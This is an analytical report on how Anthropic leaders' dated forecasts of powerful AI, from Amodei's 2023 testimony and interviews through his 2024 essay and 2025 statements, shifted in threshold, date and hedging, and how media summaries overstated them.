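# How Anthropic executives' dated AI arrival claims changed from 2023 to 2026

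## Who made the claims, and what did they say would arrive?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It develops Claude, a family of AI models that companies, government agencies and consumers use. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed for a stock market listing, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any share offering in history.

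Since 2023, Anthropic's leaders have repeatedly said publicly when AI might overtake the best human experts, usually giving dates only a few years ahead. They see new models months before customers do, so their guesses are better informed than most. They also run a company that is worth more if investors believe them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, acknowledged in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI companies can come off as propagandists when they praise the benefits of AI.

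Dario Amodei made most of the claims. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that opens a US share offering, lists him as chief executive and co-founder, and his sister Daniela Amodei as president and co-founder. Jack Clark, a former journalist, has long spoken for the company on policy. Jared Kaplan, a physicist, was the lead author of a 2020 paper on "scaling laws", the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) cites this finding as a main reason to expect very capable AI soon.

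Benjamin Mann makes his forecasts as an insider, but without the share of control that both Amodeis, Clark and Kaplan have. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* lists those four among the seven founders who are members of the company that will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. It does not list Mann, although interviewers have introduced him as a co-founder.

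### From AGI to "powerful AI"

Most public argument about the arrival of advanced AI uses the term AGI (artificial general intelligence), which roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary so much that two people who agree on what current systems can do can still disagree about whether AGI has been achieved or is decades away. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, traces the term's revival to the 2010s, when companies such as OpenAI adopted it as shorthand for machines that would rival and then surpass human intelligence, and later made it central to their marketing.

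Amodei avoids the term "AGI". In a footnote to the 2024 essay he calls it imprecise and loaded with science-fiction baggage and hype, and he prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". He objects partly because he dislikes hearing AI leaders discuss the world after AGI as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. Changing the term probably does not free him from the same criticism, since the AI Now Institute cites his own talk of geniuses in a data center as an example of the sublime imagery that AI firms invoke. But he did define his preferred term in writing, which makes his dates easier to check than most AGI forecasts.

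The definition has six properties:

1. The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
2. It can use every channel open to a person working remotely: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It works through them with more skill than the most capable humans in the world.
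3. It can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and carry it out alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow software or physical processes may hold them back.
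6. The copies can work on unrelated jobs or cooperate on one, as human teams do.

Amodei summarizes all this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In the 2026 essay he asks readers to imagine this country as 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027.

This standard is in one respect higher than AGI as most people use the term, because equalling an ordinary professional would not be enough. A model must also have all the properties at once. One that proves a famous theorem but cannot work for a week without supervision does not qualify, and neither does a brilliant model too expensive to run in large numbers. The last two properties concern quantity more than intelligence. Amodei ties the millions of copies to the size he expected computing clusters to reach by about 2027, so the definition itself includes a rough date.

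Amodei's definition of powerful AI is hard to apply because he names no test or judge, and "most relevant fields" leaves open which fields matter and how many make "most". Two honest people could disagree over whether the same model met the definition.

Amodei also distinguishes the arrival of powerful AI from its effects. Much of *Machines of Loving Grace* is about what might happen in the five to ten years after arrival, such as the defeat of most diseases. Amodei rejects the idea that a country of geniuses would transform the world in days, since experiments take time, data may be missing, and laws and habits change slowly. He therefore doesn't expect a cure for cancer as soon as powerful AI arrives. He makes the same distinction in 2026 when he explains how he can expect AI "more capable than everyone" in one to two years while allowing one to five years for the disruption of half of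 entry-level white-collar jobs.

Anthropic's definition is looser than Amodei's, so a system could meet the company's and fall short of his. In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) listed four properties of powerful AI in its reply to a White House request for advice on a national AI plan. The list calls for abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners, where Amodei had written "smarter than". It leaves out the millions of copies and their speed, although Anthropic kept the image of a country of geniuses. In January 2026 Amodei repeated his original six properties almost word for word, so his dates from the two essays refer to the same thing.

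Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors and each generation speeds up the next, becomes more prominent in the later statements. In 2024 Amodei discussed it in a footnote, where he said that powerful AI would probably help create still more powerful AI, but with less effect than readers might imagine, because extra intelligence soon runs into other limits. In January 2026 he made it part of his main argument, saying that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and that the point at which one generation of AI autonomously builds the next might be only one to two years away. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets "closing the loop" in this sense as the core of the company's business plan. Any record of forecasts needs a separate entry for recursive self-improvement, because an AI system might design its successor without being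 able to write a good novel or run a biology laboratory.

### The parts of a dated claim

These forecasts have four parts: the threshold, meaning the capability that is supposed to exist; the date; how firmly the speaker makes the claim; and the conditions under which it holds. Typical conditions are that no war cuts off the supply of advanced chips, that regulation does not stop development, and that scaling (adding more computing power and training) continues and keeps producing better models. If a condition fails, the forecast no longer applies and can't be tested.

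Even within a single document the parts combine in quite different ways:

| Statement | Threshold | Date | How firmly | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or 2027 | "could", "as soon as" | Current research trajectories |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI | During the Trump administration, which ends in January 2029 | "will" | None |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI | One to two years | "could", "as little as" | None |
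| Amodei, January 2026 | AI that autonomously builds the next generation | One to two years | "may" | None |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI better than humans at essentially everything | A few years at most | "cannot possibly be more" | The exponential continues |

The two claims of March 2025 come from the same letter. One gives an earlier date with a hedge, and the other gives a later date without one, so someone could quote the first to show that Anthropic was cautious or the second to show that it was certain. In the last row, "cannot possibly" is very strong language, but it depends on an "if", and Amodei adds that the continuation of the exponential "is not certain". Without the condition, he appears to have guaranteed superhuman AI within a few years.

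Arrival dates are given either as calendar dates, such as "late 2026", or as relative windows counted from the day of speaking, such as "two to three years". A relative window has to be converted to calendar dates before it can be compared with other forecasts, which is done by adding both ends of the window to the date of the statement. If an executive says "two to three years" in June 2024, the forecast is for June 2026 to June 2027. If the same executive repeats those words in June 2025, the forecast is for June 2027 to June 2028, though a listener who hears only the phrase will think the speaker is consistent. The forecast has moved a year later in the year between the statements, which gives a slip ratio of 1 (the movement of the date divided by the time between the statements).

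Amodei writes in his 2026 essay that, as he had written in *Machines of Loving Grace*, powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away. The earlier essay gives a calendar date, "as early as 2026". Counted from January 2026, one to two years means January 2027 to January 2028, so the sentence reads as a repetition, but its earliest date is later than the one he gave before. Converting relative estimates to calendar dates is imprecise, because an interview may be published some weeks after it took place and a phrase like "two to three years" is itself approximate. A difference of a month or two between converted windows therefore means little.

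A date can also be an earliest date or a central estimate. "As early as", "as soon as" and "as little as" introduce an earliest date, the soonest the speaker thinks the event could happen. A central estimate is the date by which the speaker thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and it may be years later. If 2026 ends without powerful AI, a central estimate of 2026 will look poor, though a single miss does not refute it. The claim that powerful AI could have come as early as 2026 would not be contradicted. This makes earliest dates safe to give but not much use for planning, unless they come with a probability.

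Amodei rarely states a central estimate explicitly. In his 2026 essay, he gives "a decent chance" of powerful AI in one to two years and "a very strong chance" in the next few. "Decent" might mean 30% or 60%, so his central estimate could fall within two years or somewhat later.

### Which statements count

A statement is worth testing only if it is public, attributable and dated. Anyone can consult the original of a public statement, whether it is an essay, a recorded interview, testimony or a filing. An attributable statement comes from a named speaker or a document that Anthropic issued, though a company document is evidence of the company's position, not necessarily of Amodei's. A dated statement was made on a known day or in a known month and says when the event should happen. These criteria exclude remarks that AI will arrive "soon", which give no date, and anonymous accounts of what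 executives believe in private.

Headlines and news summaries fail on attribution because they are a journalist's words. They also tend to keep the threshold and the date but omit the rest. In coverage of *The Adolescence of Technology*, for example, Fortune (2026) reported that powerful AI "may materialize as soon as the next one to two years", which is close to what Amodei wrote. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), however, attributed to him a "strong belief" that within a year or two "we will face" a country of geniuses in a datacenter. Amodei had expressly denied claiming that powerful AI would definitely arrive in that time. He wrote of a very strong chance that it would arrive in the next few years, so Axios in effect applied his confidence about the longer period to the shorter one.

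Anthropic, like journalists, has overstated its forecasts when summarizing them. Its letter to the White House said powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but the web page introducing the letter said "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The summary changes "could" to "will", drops "as soon as", and excludes most of 2027. The page also credits the forecast to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had allowed that powerful AI might take much longer. The page counts as a statement by Anthropic, which published it under its own name, but it is no better than a headline as evidence of what Amodei forecast in 2024.

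## What dates did they give in 2023?

In 2023 Anthropic and Amodei made at least five dated claims, predicting advances that ranged from a model that could pass for an educated person in conversation to AI that matched people at most tasks. In 2007 Amodei told a friend that the Singularity, the point at which AI outstrips the human brain, would arrive by 2040, according to a New York Times report published shortly before Anthropic's listing and cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan Of AI*.

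### Human-level AI within a decade

Anthropic made its first claim of the year in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay from 8 March. It wrote that AI's impact might rival that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and could start to arrive "perhaps in the coming decade". In a footnote, it put the chance of developing "broadly human-level AI systems" within ten years, or by March 2033, at more than 10%.

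Anthropic based the figure on the growth in computing power used to train models. It estimated that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, took about 250 times as much computation to train as its predecessor GPT-2, and that the best models of 2023 took about 50 times as much as GPT-3. It expected a further 1,000-fold increase over the next five years. If the scaling laws held, the resulting gain in capability would be larger than either of the earlier ones, and many people at Anthropic felt it could bring human-level performance across most tasks.

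That last step depends on judgment, as Anthropic admitted. Scaling laws predict how much better a model gets at guessing the next word, but someone then has to guess what that improvement will be worth in practice. Most of the internal disagreement was about this. The factor of 1,000 is also less dramatic than it looks, because under the scaling laws improvement depends on the number of tenfold increases in computation. A factor of 1,000 is three such increases, compared with roughly 2.4 between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But Anthropic's calculation left out better algorithms, which would have made the forecast more aggressive.

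"More than 10%" is also only a lower bound, consistent with an estimate of 15% or 90%. Anthropic was more confident in the main text, where it described a future in which AI might soon exceed human abilities across a broad range and most or all knowledge work might become automatable. It said it tended to think this picture "more likely than not", though its own work might have biased it. But it gave no date beyond "the not-too-distant future", so the essay contains no central estimate for human-level AI.

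The company kept the cautious wording all year. In December, Kaplan (2023) told senators in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* that the impact of AI could start to arrive "perhaps in the coming decade". Amodei had begun warning them about the next two to three years more than four months earlier. Kaplan repeated the March essay almost word for word, so his statement is weak evidence of what he personally expected.

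Anthropic was less cautious with investors. In April, AIwire (2023) quoted a pitch deck that TechCrunch had obtained, from when Anthropic was trying to raise $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. The deck predicted that the companies with the best "2025/26 models will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up", and that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. The first prediction is worded more firmly, but it is about competition. A company might build an unbeatable lead with models well short of human level, or reach human level with rivals close behind. The deck is good evidence that Anthropic expected the models of 2025 and 2026 to matter a great deal, but poor evidence of when it expected human-level AI. It was also a private sales document that reached the public second-hand.

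### Biological weapons in two to three years

Amodei gave much closer dates on 25 July 2023, when he testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) sorted the risks of AI by how soon they would arrive. Amodei said bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems. He expected AI to be much better at science and engineering in two to three years, and therefore more dangerous in the wrong hands. He classed the possibility that autonomous AI could threaten all of humanity as a long-term risk and gave no date for it.

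He spent most of his time on biology. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to find out whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon. Some steps require specialized knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, which helps protect the public. The AI systems of 2023 could supply some of this knowledge, but "incompletely and unreliably".

The following week Amodei explained the finding to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. He said much of the missing knowledge was know-how, such as recognizing from a failed laboratory procedure that the temperature had been too low. The models mostly couldn't provide it, and even when they could, they sometimes made things up. He thought this unreliability was "keeping us safe".

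In his testimony, Amodei used a general argument about the speed of progress to explain why two to three years would close the gap. He measured the power of an AI system roughly by multiplying the number of chips used in training, the speed of the chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing 2 to 5 times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. His low figures multiply to nearly 6 times a year and his high figures to 20 times, so the total increase over two to three years would be between about 30 and 8,000 times. This range is enormous, and it measures what goes into a model, which isn't enough to predict the month when the model will be able to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure.

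The March essay's 1,000-fold increase in computing power over five years is about a fourfold increase per year, before any gains from algorithms. That is within the July range for chips alone. The shorter dates in July therefore probably came from a lower threshold, and Amodei need not have changed his mind about how fast computing power would grow.

His more specific argument was that older models were worse at the missing steps than newer ones, and he told Patel that the trend pointed to "a real problem" in two or three years. Patel suggested that a model might go from getting a step right one time in a hundred to one time in ten, and Amodei agreed. On this view, occasional success is a warning sign because reliable success tends to follow. Amodei had seen the same gradual improvement in arithmetic, where the probability that a model assigned to the right answer rose from one in a million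 to one in a thousand long before the model started answering correctly.

Earlier in the same interview, Amodei had told Patel that specific abilities are "very hard to predict". A model's average error falls so smoothly that researchers can sometimes forecast it to several significant figures, but he compared predicting when a particular skill will appear to predicting the weather on a particular day. His biological forecast was about a particular skill, so "a straightforward extrapolation", as he had called it in his testimony a week before the interview, seems too strong.

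Amodei did not claim certainty, however. He told the senators that there was "a substantial risk". In the interview, Patel brought up OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2 for fear of misuse, which was announced in a post that Amodei co-wrote, and said the fear now looked laughable. Amodei answered that the post had described an experiment in being careful, and that researchers now had far more evidence. But he wouldn't put the biological risk at 100%, and added that "it could be 50-50". This is the closest he came to a central estimate in either the testimony or the interview, and it applies only to biological weapons.

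In writing, Amodei also put a condition on the claim, warning only of what AI might make possible if nobody put suitable safeguards in place. He left the condition out when he spoke, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). With the condition, a company that trained a dangerous model but blocked dangerous requests would not have proved him wrong, so a fair test has to measure what the model could do without its safeguards.

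In the same testimony, Amodei applied the same window of two to three years to science. He said AI "may facilitate extraordinary insights" across much of science and engineering, causing a revolution in discovery. He gave no probability, and "facilitate" leaves open how much of the work people would still do. It might mean a tool that helped a biologist notice a pattern or a system that ran the whole project.

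### An educated person for an hour

The best-known 2023 date comes from the Patel interview. Patel asked when AI would be "kind of human level", and Amodei said it depended on the threshold. He then chose an easy one, a model that would seem "basically like a generally well educated human" to someone who talked to it for an hour or so. He said this "could happen in two or three years", which means by about August 2025 or August 2026.

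This test is based on the impression a model makes. It resembles the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and doesn't measure whether the model can finish a week's work or discover anything. The threshold is far below the one Amodei later set for powerful AI, since most well-educated people are much less capable than a Nobel Prize winner.

Amodei distinguished the conversational threshold from three harder ones. A model that passed it might not be able to take over most AI research or seriously change how the economy works, and he suspected it would not yet be dangerous enough to threaten human existence. He said these things might happen "at various times after that", and that the picture became "a little murky". When Patel asked about training runs a few years ahead, Amodei said he didn't think models would have enough autonomy within two years for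 some of the problems of losing control to be a worry, though such problems "might not be very far behind".

Patel found the gap puzzling. If a model can pass for an educated person, why can't it do an educated person's job? Amodei gave two reasons:

- **Skill.** To speed up AI research, a model has to help the thousand or so people who are best at it, and being better than the average person at every task is not enough for that.
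- **Friction.** A chatbot may be able to do a customer service job in principle, but a company still has to fit it into the way its staff work, and this takes time however clever the model is.

He also kept the thresholds apart because AI's abilities were too uneven for it to become "human level" at a single moment. He had once expected the range of human ability to be narrow, so that AI would pass quickly from below the least capable person to above the most capable. He changed his mind after seeing the models of 2023. They could write a page without the letter E, perhaps better than any person, but they made "really dumb mistakes" in simple mathematical proofs and lost track of long tasks. He compared Claude to an intern in most areas and a savant in a few.

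He agreed with Patel that the models had made no big scientific discoveries, even though they had absorbed more facts than any scientist. He thought they lacked skill and that more scaling would supply it. Biology seemed closest, because discoveries there depend heavily on knowing many facts and connecting them, and he described models as "just on the cusp" of doing so. He expected AI to become the main contributor to scientific progress "at some point", but gave no date.

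Earlier in the interview, Amodei made a remark that may have been less cautious. He listed several thresholds, including catastrophic misuse, AI taking over research from humans, and AI that could do what the average person does economically, and said he suspected that "they will all come within a few years". If he meant a few years from 2023, this was the boldest forecast in the interview, much bolder than the one about an hour-long conversation. But he may have meant only that they would come within a few years of one another. The transcript fits both readings, and "a few years" is too vague to test under either.

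### What could delay it

Amodei thought the main thing that could stop the two-or-three-year forecast from coming true was a deliberate slowdown, whether companies chose one for safety reasons or governments imposed one. Otherwise, he thought there was enough money and enough chips to keep scaling. He expected spending on the largest models to rise about 100-fold.

He also gave Patel several reasons progress might stall by itself. Developers might run out of training data or computing power, though he wouldn't have bet on either. The architecture might be wrong, which he thought unlikely. If a much bigger model in 2024 turned out to be no better, he would blame the training method. Models learned by predicting the next word, which gives most weight to common words and might give too little to the rare ones that matter most in, say, difficult programming. Developers would then have to rely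 on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and progress would slow because someone has to design the rewards.

"We could hit a wall tomorrow," Amodei said, although he would have been very surprised. He was more doubtful about predicting AI's effect on the economy, and called his own track record there "terrible". Three years later, he told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two", which is a large margin for a forecast of two or three years.

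### How the claims ran together

Three of the claims share almost the same date, which makes them easy to confuse:

| Source | What would arrive | By when | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Broadly human-level AI | March 2033 | More than 10% |
| Investor deck, via AIwire, April | Leading companies too far ahead to catch | After the 2025/26 models | "will" |
| Amodei, July | AI that supplies every missing step in a biological attack | July 2025 to July 2026 | "substantial risk"; a week later, "could be 50-50" |
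| Amodei, July | Extraordinary insights across much of science and engineering | July 2025 to July 2026 | "may" |
| Amodei to Patel, about August | A model that seems well educated for an hour | About August 2025 to August 2026 | "could" |
| Amodei to Patel, about August | AI that takes over most AI research or transforms the economy | No clear date | "may" |

People began shortening the claims almost at once. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the July hearing, had read the written testimony beforehand. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he said before Amodei spoke that several witnesses "put the timeline at 2 years" for the worst biological dangers, and added that it might be shorter. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* gave the timeline as "as little as two years". Both versions dropped the third year from the range.

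The threshold also became less specific. About 47 minutes after Amodei described a model that seems educated for an hour, Patel asked him about models "getting to human level in some things in two to three years". This is a reasonable paraphrase in conversation, but it omits the one-hour limit. If someone also drops "in some things", the forecast becomes human-level AI, or "AGI", in two to three years.

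Amodei did not forecast AGI within two or three years in either the testimony or the interview. He used the term several times while talking to Patel, about China, cybersecurity and who should govern the technology, but never for what might arrive in that period. The shortened version combines his nearest date with a threshold that he had expressly placed later. Anyone who uses it to measure whether his dates have moved will be comparing forecasts of two different capabilities, a model that can hold an hour's conversation and a "country of geniuses".

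## How did "two to three years" become "2026 or 2027"?

In 2023 Amodei gave his dates as a number of years from when he was speaking, and by the end of 2024 he was naming calendar years. Part of the change is arithmetic, since two to three years from November 2024 is November 2026 to November 2027, which most people would shorten to "2026 or 2027". But he was also predicting a much more demanding capability by then, and within four months he went from giving the earliest date it could arrive to giving the most likely date.

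### Budgets of $10 billion

In mid-2024 Amodei based his forecast on money. In the 26 June episode of the podcast In Good Company, *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024), Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's oil fund, asked him how far away AGI was. Amodei said he no longer thought of AGI as arriving at a single point in time, because models were getting steadily smarter, as a child does.

He gave a forecast anyway. A leading model cost about $100 million to train, and some already in training cost closer to $1 billion. He thought budgets would reach $10 billion or $100 billion "in 2025, 2026, maybe 2027". If algorithms and chips also kept improving, he thought there was "a good chance" that by then some models would be "better than most humans at most things".

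The years in this forecast apply to the budgets. He gave the AI "a good chance" only if those budgets arrived and algorithms and chips improved, so his overall probability was presumably somewhat lower than that phrase suggests. The budgets are also vague. He later wrote that spending ten times as much might turn an undergraduate-level model into a PhD-level one, in which case $10 billion and $100 billion would buy quite different systems.

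"Better than most humans at most things" is a harder threshold than the one he gave Patel in 2023, which only required a model to seem well educated for an hour, but it is still far below powerful AI. Taken literally, the phrase could describe a model that beats just over half of people at just over half of tasks, and a model could beat most people at molecular biology without knowing much about it.

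Tangen was also one of the few people who could have paid for a training run of that size. He pointed out that Anthropic didn't have that much money. Amodei replied that the company had raised a little over $8 billion and was "always interested" in reaching the next level of scale. Amodei may well have believed the forecast, but it was also a reason to invest in Anthropic.

### "As early as 2026"

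In October Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which sets a higher threshold and argues much less about timing. He wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", and in the same sentence that it could also take "much longer". He gave no probability and no latest date. He said the timing could fill a separate essay, and asked readers to assume powerful AI would come "reasonably soon" so that he could discuss what would follow.

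He therefore gave almost no reason for choosing 2026. The closest is the cluster size in his definition of powerful AI, but he expected clusters that large by about 2027, a year after his earliest date. An AI that was intelligent enough in 2026 might not have met the whole definition until more hardware was available.

Some summaries applied Amodei's date to the benefits of powerful AI, though he had given it only for the AI's arrival. Marketing AI Institute's *Anthropic CEO Makes Radical New AI Predictions* described a future of doubled lifespans and cured diseases, and reported that Amodei thought it could begin to unfold as early as 2026. EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace,' Is Like a Breath of Fresh Air* (2024) similarly applied the date to his "joyful visions". Both wrote "begin", so neither was exactly wrong, but someone who read only these summaries could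 easily expect cures in 2026.

### One level a year

The following month, Lex Fridman asked Amodei when powerful AI would arrive, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Amodei said he was "not at all confident" and predicted that people would crop out this warning and repeat the years he was about to give as if he were certain of them. He then worked out the date aloud.

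He said models had been at the level of a high school student two years earlier and an undergraduate one year earlier, and were now "starting to get to PhD level". They still lacked some abilities, but developers were adding abilities such as image generation and computer use (operating a computer as a person would). At about one level a year, models would soon pass the best human professionals. He said this pace "does make you think that we'll get there by 2026 or 2027".

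He called this "totally unscientific", but scores on SWE-bench, a test made up of real software engineering tasks, pointed the same way. The best score was 3% or 4% at the start of 2024, and by October an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 50%. Amodei guessed that models would reach 90% in another ten months to a year. At a constant rate of improvement they would get there in under nine months, so he was allowing for some slowing. He pointed out that scores had to level off because no model can exceed 100%. That ceiling also means SWE-bench can't measure how far models will surpass ordinary professionals.

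He also estimated that the leading companies were spending roughly $1 billion in 2024, within a factor of three, and expected that to rise to a few billion in 2025 and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026. He thought they would probably be aiming for clusters costing $100 billion by 2027. In June he had said that training runs of about $10 billion could start in 2025, roughly a year earlier than in this new schedule. He didn't push back his dates for AI to match, which suggests he was now relying more on what models could already do than on how much companies would spend.

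In November 2024, Amodei gave "2026 or 2027" as the date if nothing went wrong, not as his best guess. He told Fridman that he didn't "fully believe the straight line extrapolation" and that the most likely outcome was a "mild delay" relative to it, though he didn't know how long. He also thought it possible that powerful AI would not arrive within a hundred years, but he found this less and less plausible.

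The cropping he had predicted began with the episode's own opening clip of the extrapolation. The clip keeps the dates and the remark about a hundred years but cuts "totally unscientific", the list of things that could go wrong, and his best guess, which was a mild delay.

### The obstacles that had gone

Amodei's second reason for expecting powerful AI soon was that researchers kept overcoming the obstacles that were supposed to stop it. Critics had argued that models could learn grammar but not meaning, and later that they could make sense for a sentence but not a paragraph. By 2024 critics were saying that models couldn't reason or that developers would run out of data. When Amodei first heard such arguments, he assumed the experts were right and he was wrong. But each time, somebody found a way around the problem or a larger model no longer had it.

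Amodei concluded that there were few "truly convincing blockers" left, and far fewer than in 2020. He admitted that he was only extrapolating from past experience and had no other evidence that the next two years would be like the last ten. His argument also covers only the obstacles that people have thought of. He allowed that models might stop improving for a reason nobody understood, and that developers might then need a new architecture or training technique, although he had seen no evidence of this.

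He discussed data at greater length than any other known obstacle. The internet contains hundreds of trillions of words, but much of the text is repetitive or exists only to attract search engines, and AI may write more and more of it. He would have bet against data running out, because models can produce their own. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play Go better than any person by playing against itself, without copying human games. He thought reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, offered another way around the limit.

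Go is an unusually favorable case, however, because the rules determine who has won. Amodei made a related point about programming, where a model can run its code and see whether it works. He said that biology and hardware don't offer this. Progress in code is therefore weaker evidence about the other fields in his definition of powerful AI, such as novel writing, where a model can't run its work to find out whether it is extremely good.

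He also named obstacles that could make the forecast fail even if he was right about the science. Companies might be unable to build clusters as large as they wanted, or a war could cut the supply of AI chips ("maybe Taiwan gets blown up").

### What the school comparison leaves out

The comparison with school makes the extrapolation easy to follow, but it assumes, among other things, that the levels are evenly spaced. There is no reason to expect a model to take the same time over high school, college and a PhD just because people go through them in that order. Tens of thousands of people finish a doctorate for each one who wins a Nobel Prize, and there is no agreed level between the two, so nobody can say how many more steps the extrapolation needs.

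Amodei was also inconsistent about which level models had reached. In June he told Tangen that current models were "like early undergrads" in many subjects, or like interns. In November he said models had been at undergraduate level the previous year. In February 2026 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that models had gone from a smart high school student to a smart college student to "beginning to do PhD and professional stuff", and further in code. Outside code, this is almost what he had said fifteen months earlier. That doesn't prove progress had stalled, since he was summing up three years in a sentence, but these levels are too loose to distinguish arrival in 2026 from arrival in 2028.

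The largest assumption is that a model that knows as much as a PhD can do the work of one. Powerful AI has to carry out tasks lasting weeks, which the school levels don't measure. According to *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outside analysis by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Amodei's definition seems to require a system that could improve AI without human help at least as fast as human researchers could, and could take over virtually all the scientific work that people do remotely at most labs in most relevant fields. A model that answers exam questions at PhD level may still be a long way from this.

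Amodei's remarks about programmers in the Fridman interview are hard to reconcile with the straight line. He guessed that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be able to do most programmers' coding, in the narrow sense of writing code. But he expected people to keep "a huge role" for the next two, three or four years, which could mean until November 2028, as they moved from writing individual lines to designing whole systems. If an AI that was better than a Nobel Prize winner at programming and could work alone for weeks had arrived in 2026, it is not obvious what design work would have been left for people.

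A longer delay would resolve the tension, and so would slow adoption, which Amodei expected. Yet just before his remarks on programmers, he imagined medical progress that would otherwise take until 2100 happening "from 2027 to 2032 or something". He seems to have been using 2027 as a working date even though he had said some delay was likely.

### Both kinds of date at Davos

In January 2025 Amodei gave interviews to the Wall Street Journal and CNBC at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything* quotes him telling the Journal that he didn't know whether "it'll be 2027" when AI becomes better than almost all humans at almost everything. He said it could plausibly take longer, but he didn't think it would take "a whole bunch longer". Eventually, he said, AI would be better than all humans at everything, "even robotics".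 That last stage goes beyond powerful AI, which has no body of its own.

He also gave a relative window of two to three years. Rusanov (2025), in *«Замінить людей майже скрізь»*, a report for a Ukrainian technology site, described him as relatively confident that models would gradually become better than people at almost everything in that time. He gave CNBC the same window for his country of geniuses, according to *Anthropic CEO makes AGI predictions*, a summary by Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers. The summary described him as more confident than he had ever been and attributed the forecast to recent advances at Anthropic and elsewhere, though outsiders could not check those inside Anthropic. He otherwise repeated the argument he had made to Fridman, now comparing past "walls" to stones that a river flows around.

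Two to three years from Davos is January 2027 to January 2028, which is later than "2026 or 2027". That still fits what he had told Fridman if the mild delay was a matter of months. It also fits his remark to the Journal, where he treated 2027 as the natural guess but allowed for a later date.

Headline writers turned the same remarks into different forecasts. Slashdot's *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything' Shortly After 2027* is a fair reading of what Amodei told the Journal. A month later, The Express Tribune published *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025), although its text quoted Amodei saying he didn't know if it would be 2027. The headline made the year a deadline and lowered "almost everything" to "most tasks". Choate's *Inside Anthropic's Race to Build a Smarter Claude and Human-Level AI* (2025), a school's post about the interview,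 lowered the threshold further, to "human-level intelligence", although Amodei had described AI that surpasses almost all humans.

### DeepSeek and "most likely"

Amodei gave his firmest date about a week after Davos, in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had just released a reasoning model called R1, and shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia had fallen by about 17%. Many people concluded that China could match American AI for a fraction of the cost. Amodei argued that the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. He wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027".

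He described three trends behind this:

- **Scaling.** More spending on training gives steadily better models. As an illustration, he supposed that a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.
- **Efficiency.** Better algorithms and hardware make a given level of ability cheaper. He guessed that the gain was now about fourfold each year. Companies don't pocket the savings but spend them on smarter models.
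- **Reinforcement learning.** Companies had begun using it to train models to reason, and were still spending so little on it that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. They could therefore improve quickly just by spending more.

Amodei did not turn these trends into a date in the essay, but his figures allow a rough check. If spending rose from $1 billion in 2024 to $100 billion in 2027, it would grow about 4.6-fold a year, or about 19-fold when multiplied by the fourfold gain in efficiency. He thought a tenfold increase might separate an undergraduate from a PhD, so models would advance slightly more than one such step a year, close to the pace he described to Fridman. Even if spending reached only $10 billion by 2027, combined growth would be about ninefold a year, or nearly one step.

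The calculation supports the pace if his guess about efficiency is right and each tenfold increase keeps producing the same improvement, but it doesn't show how many steps are needed. The inputs also weren't growing much faster than in 2023. The figures he gave the Senate that July implied growth of between 6 and 20 times a year, so he was now expecting more from about the same growth.

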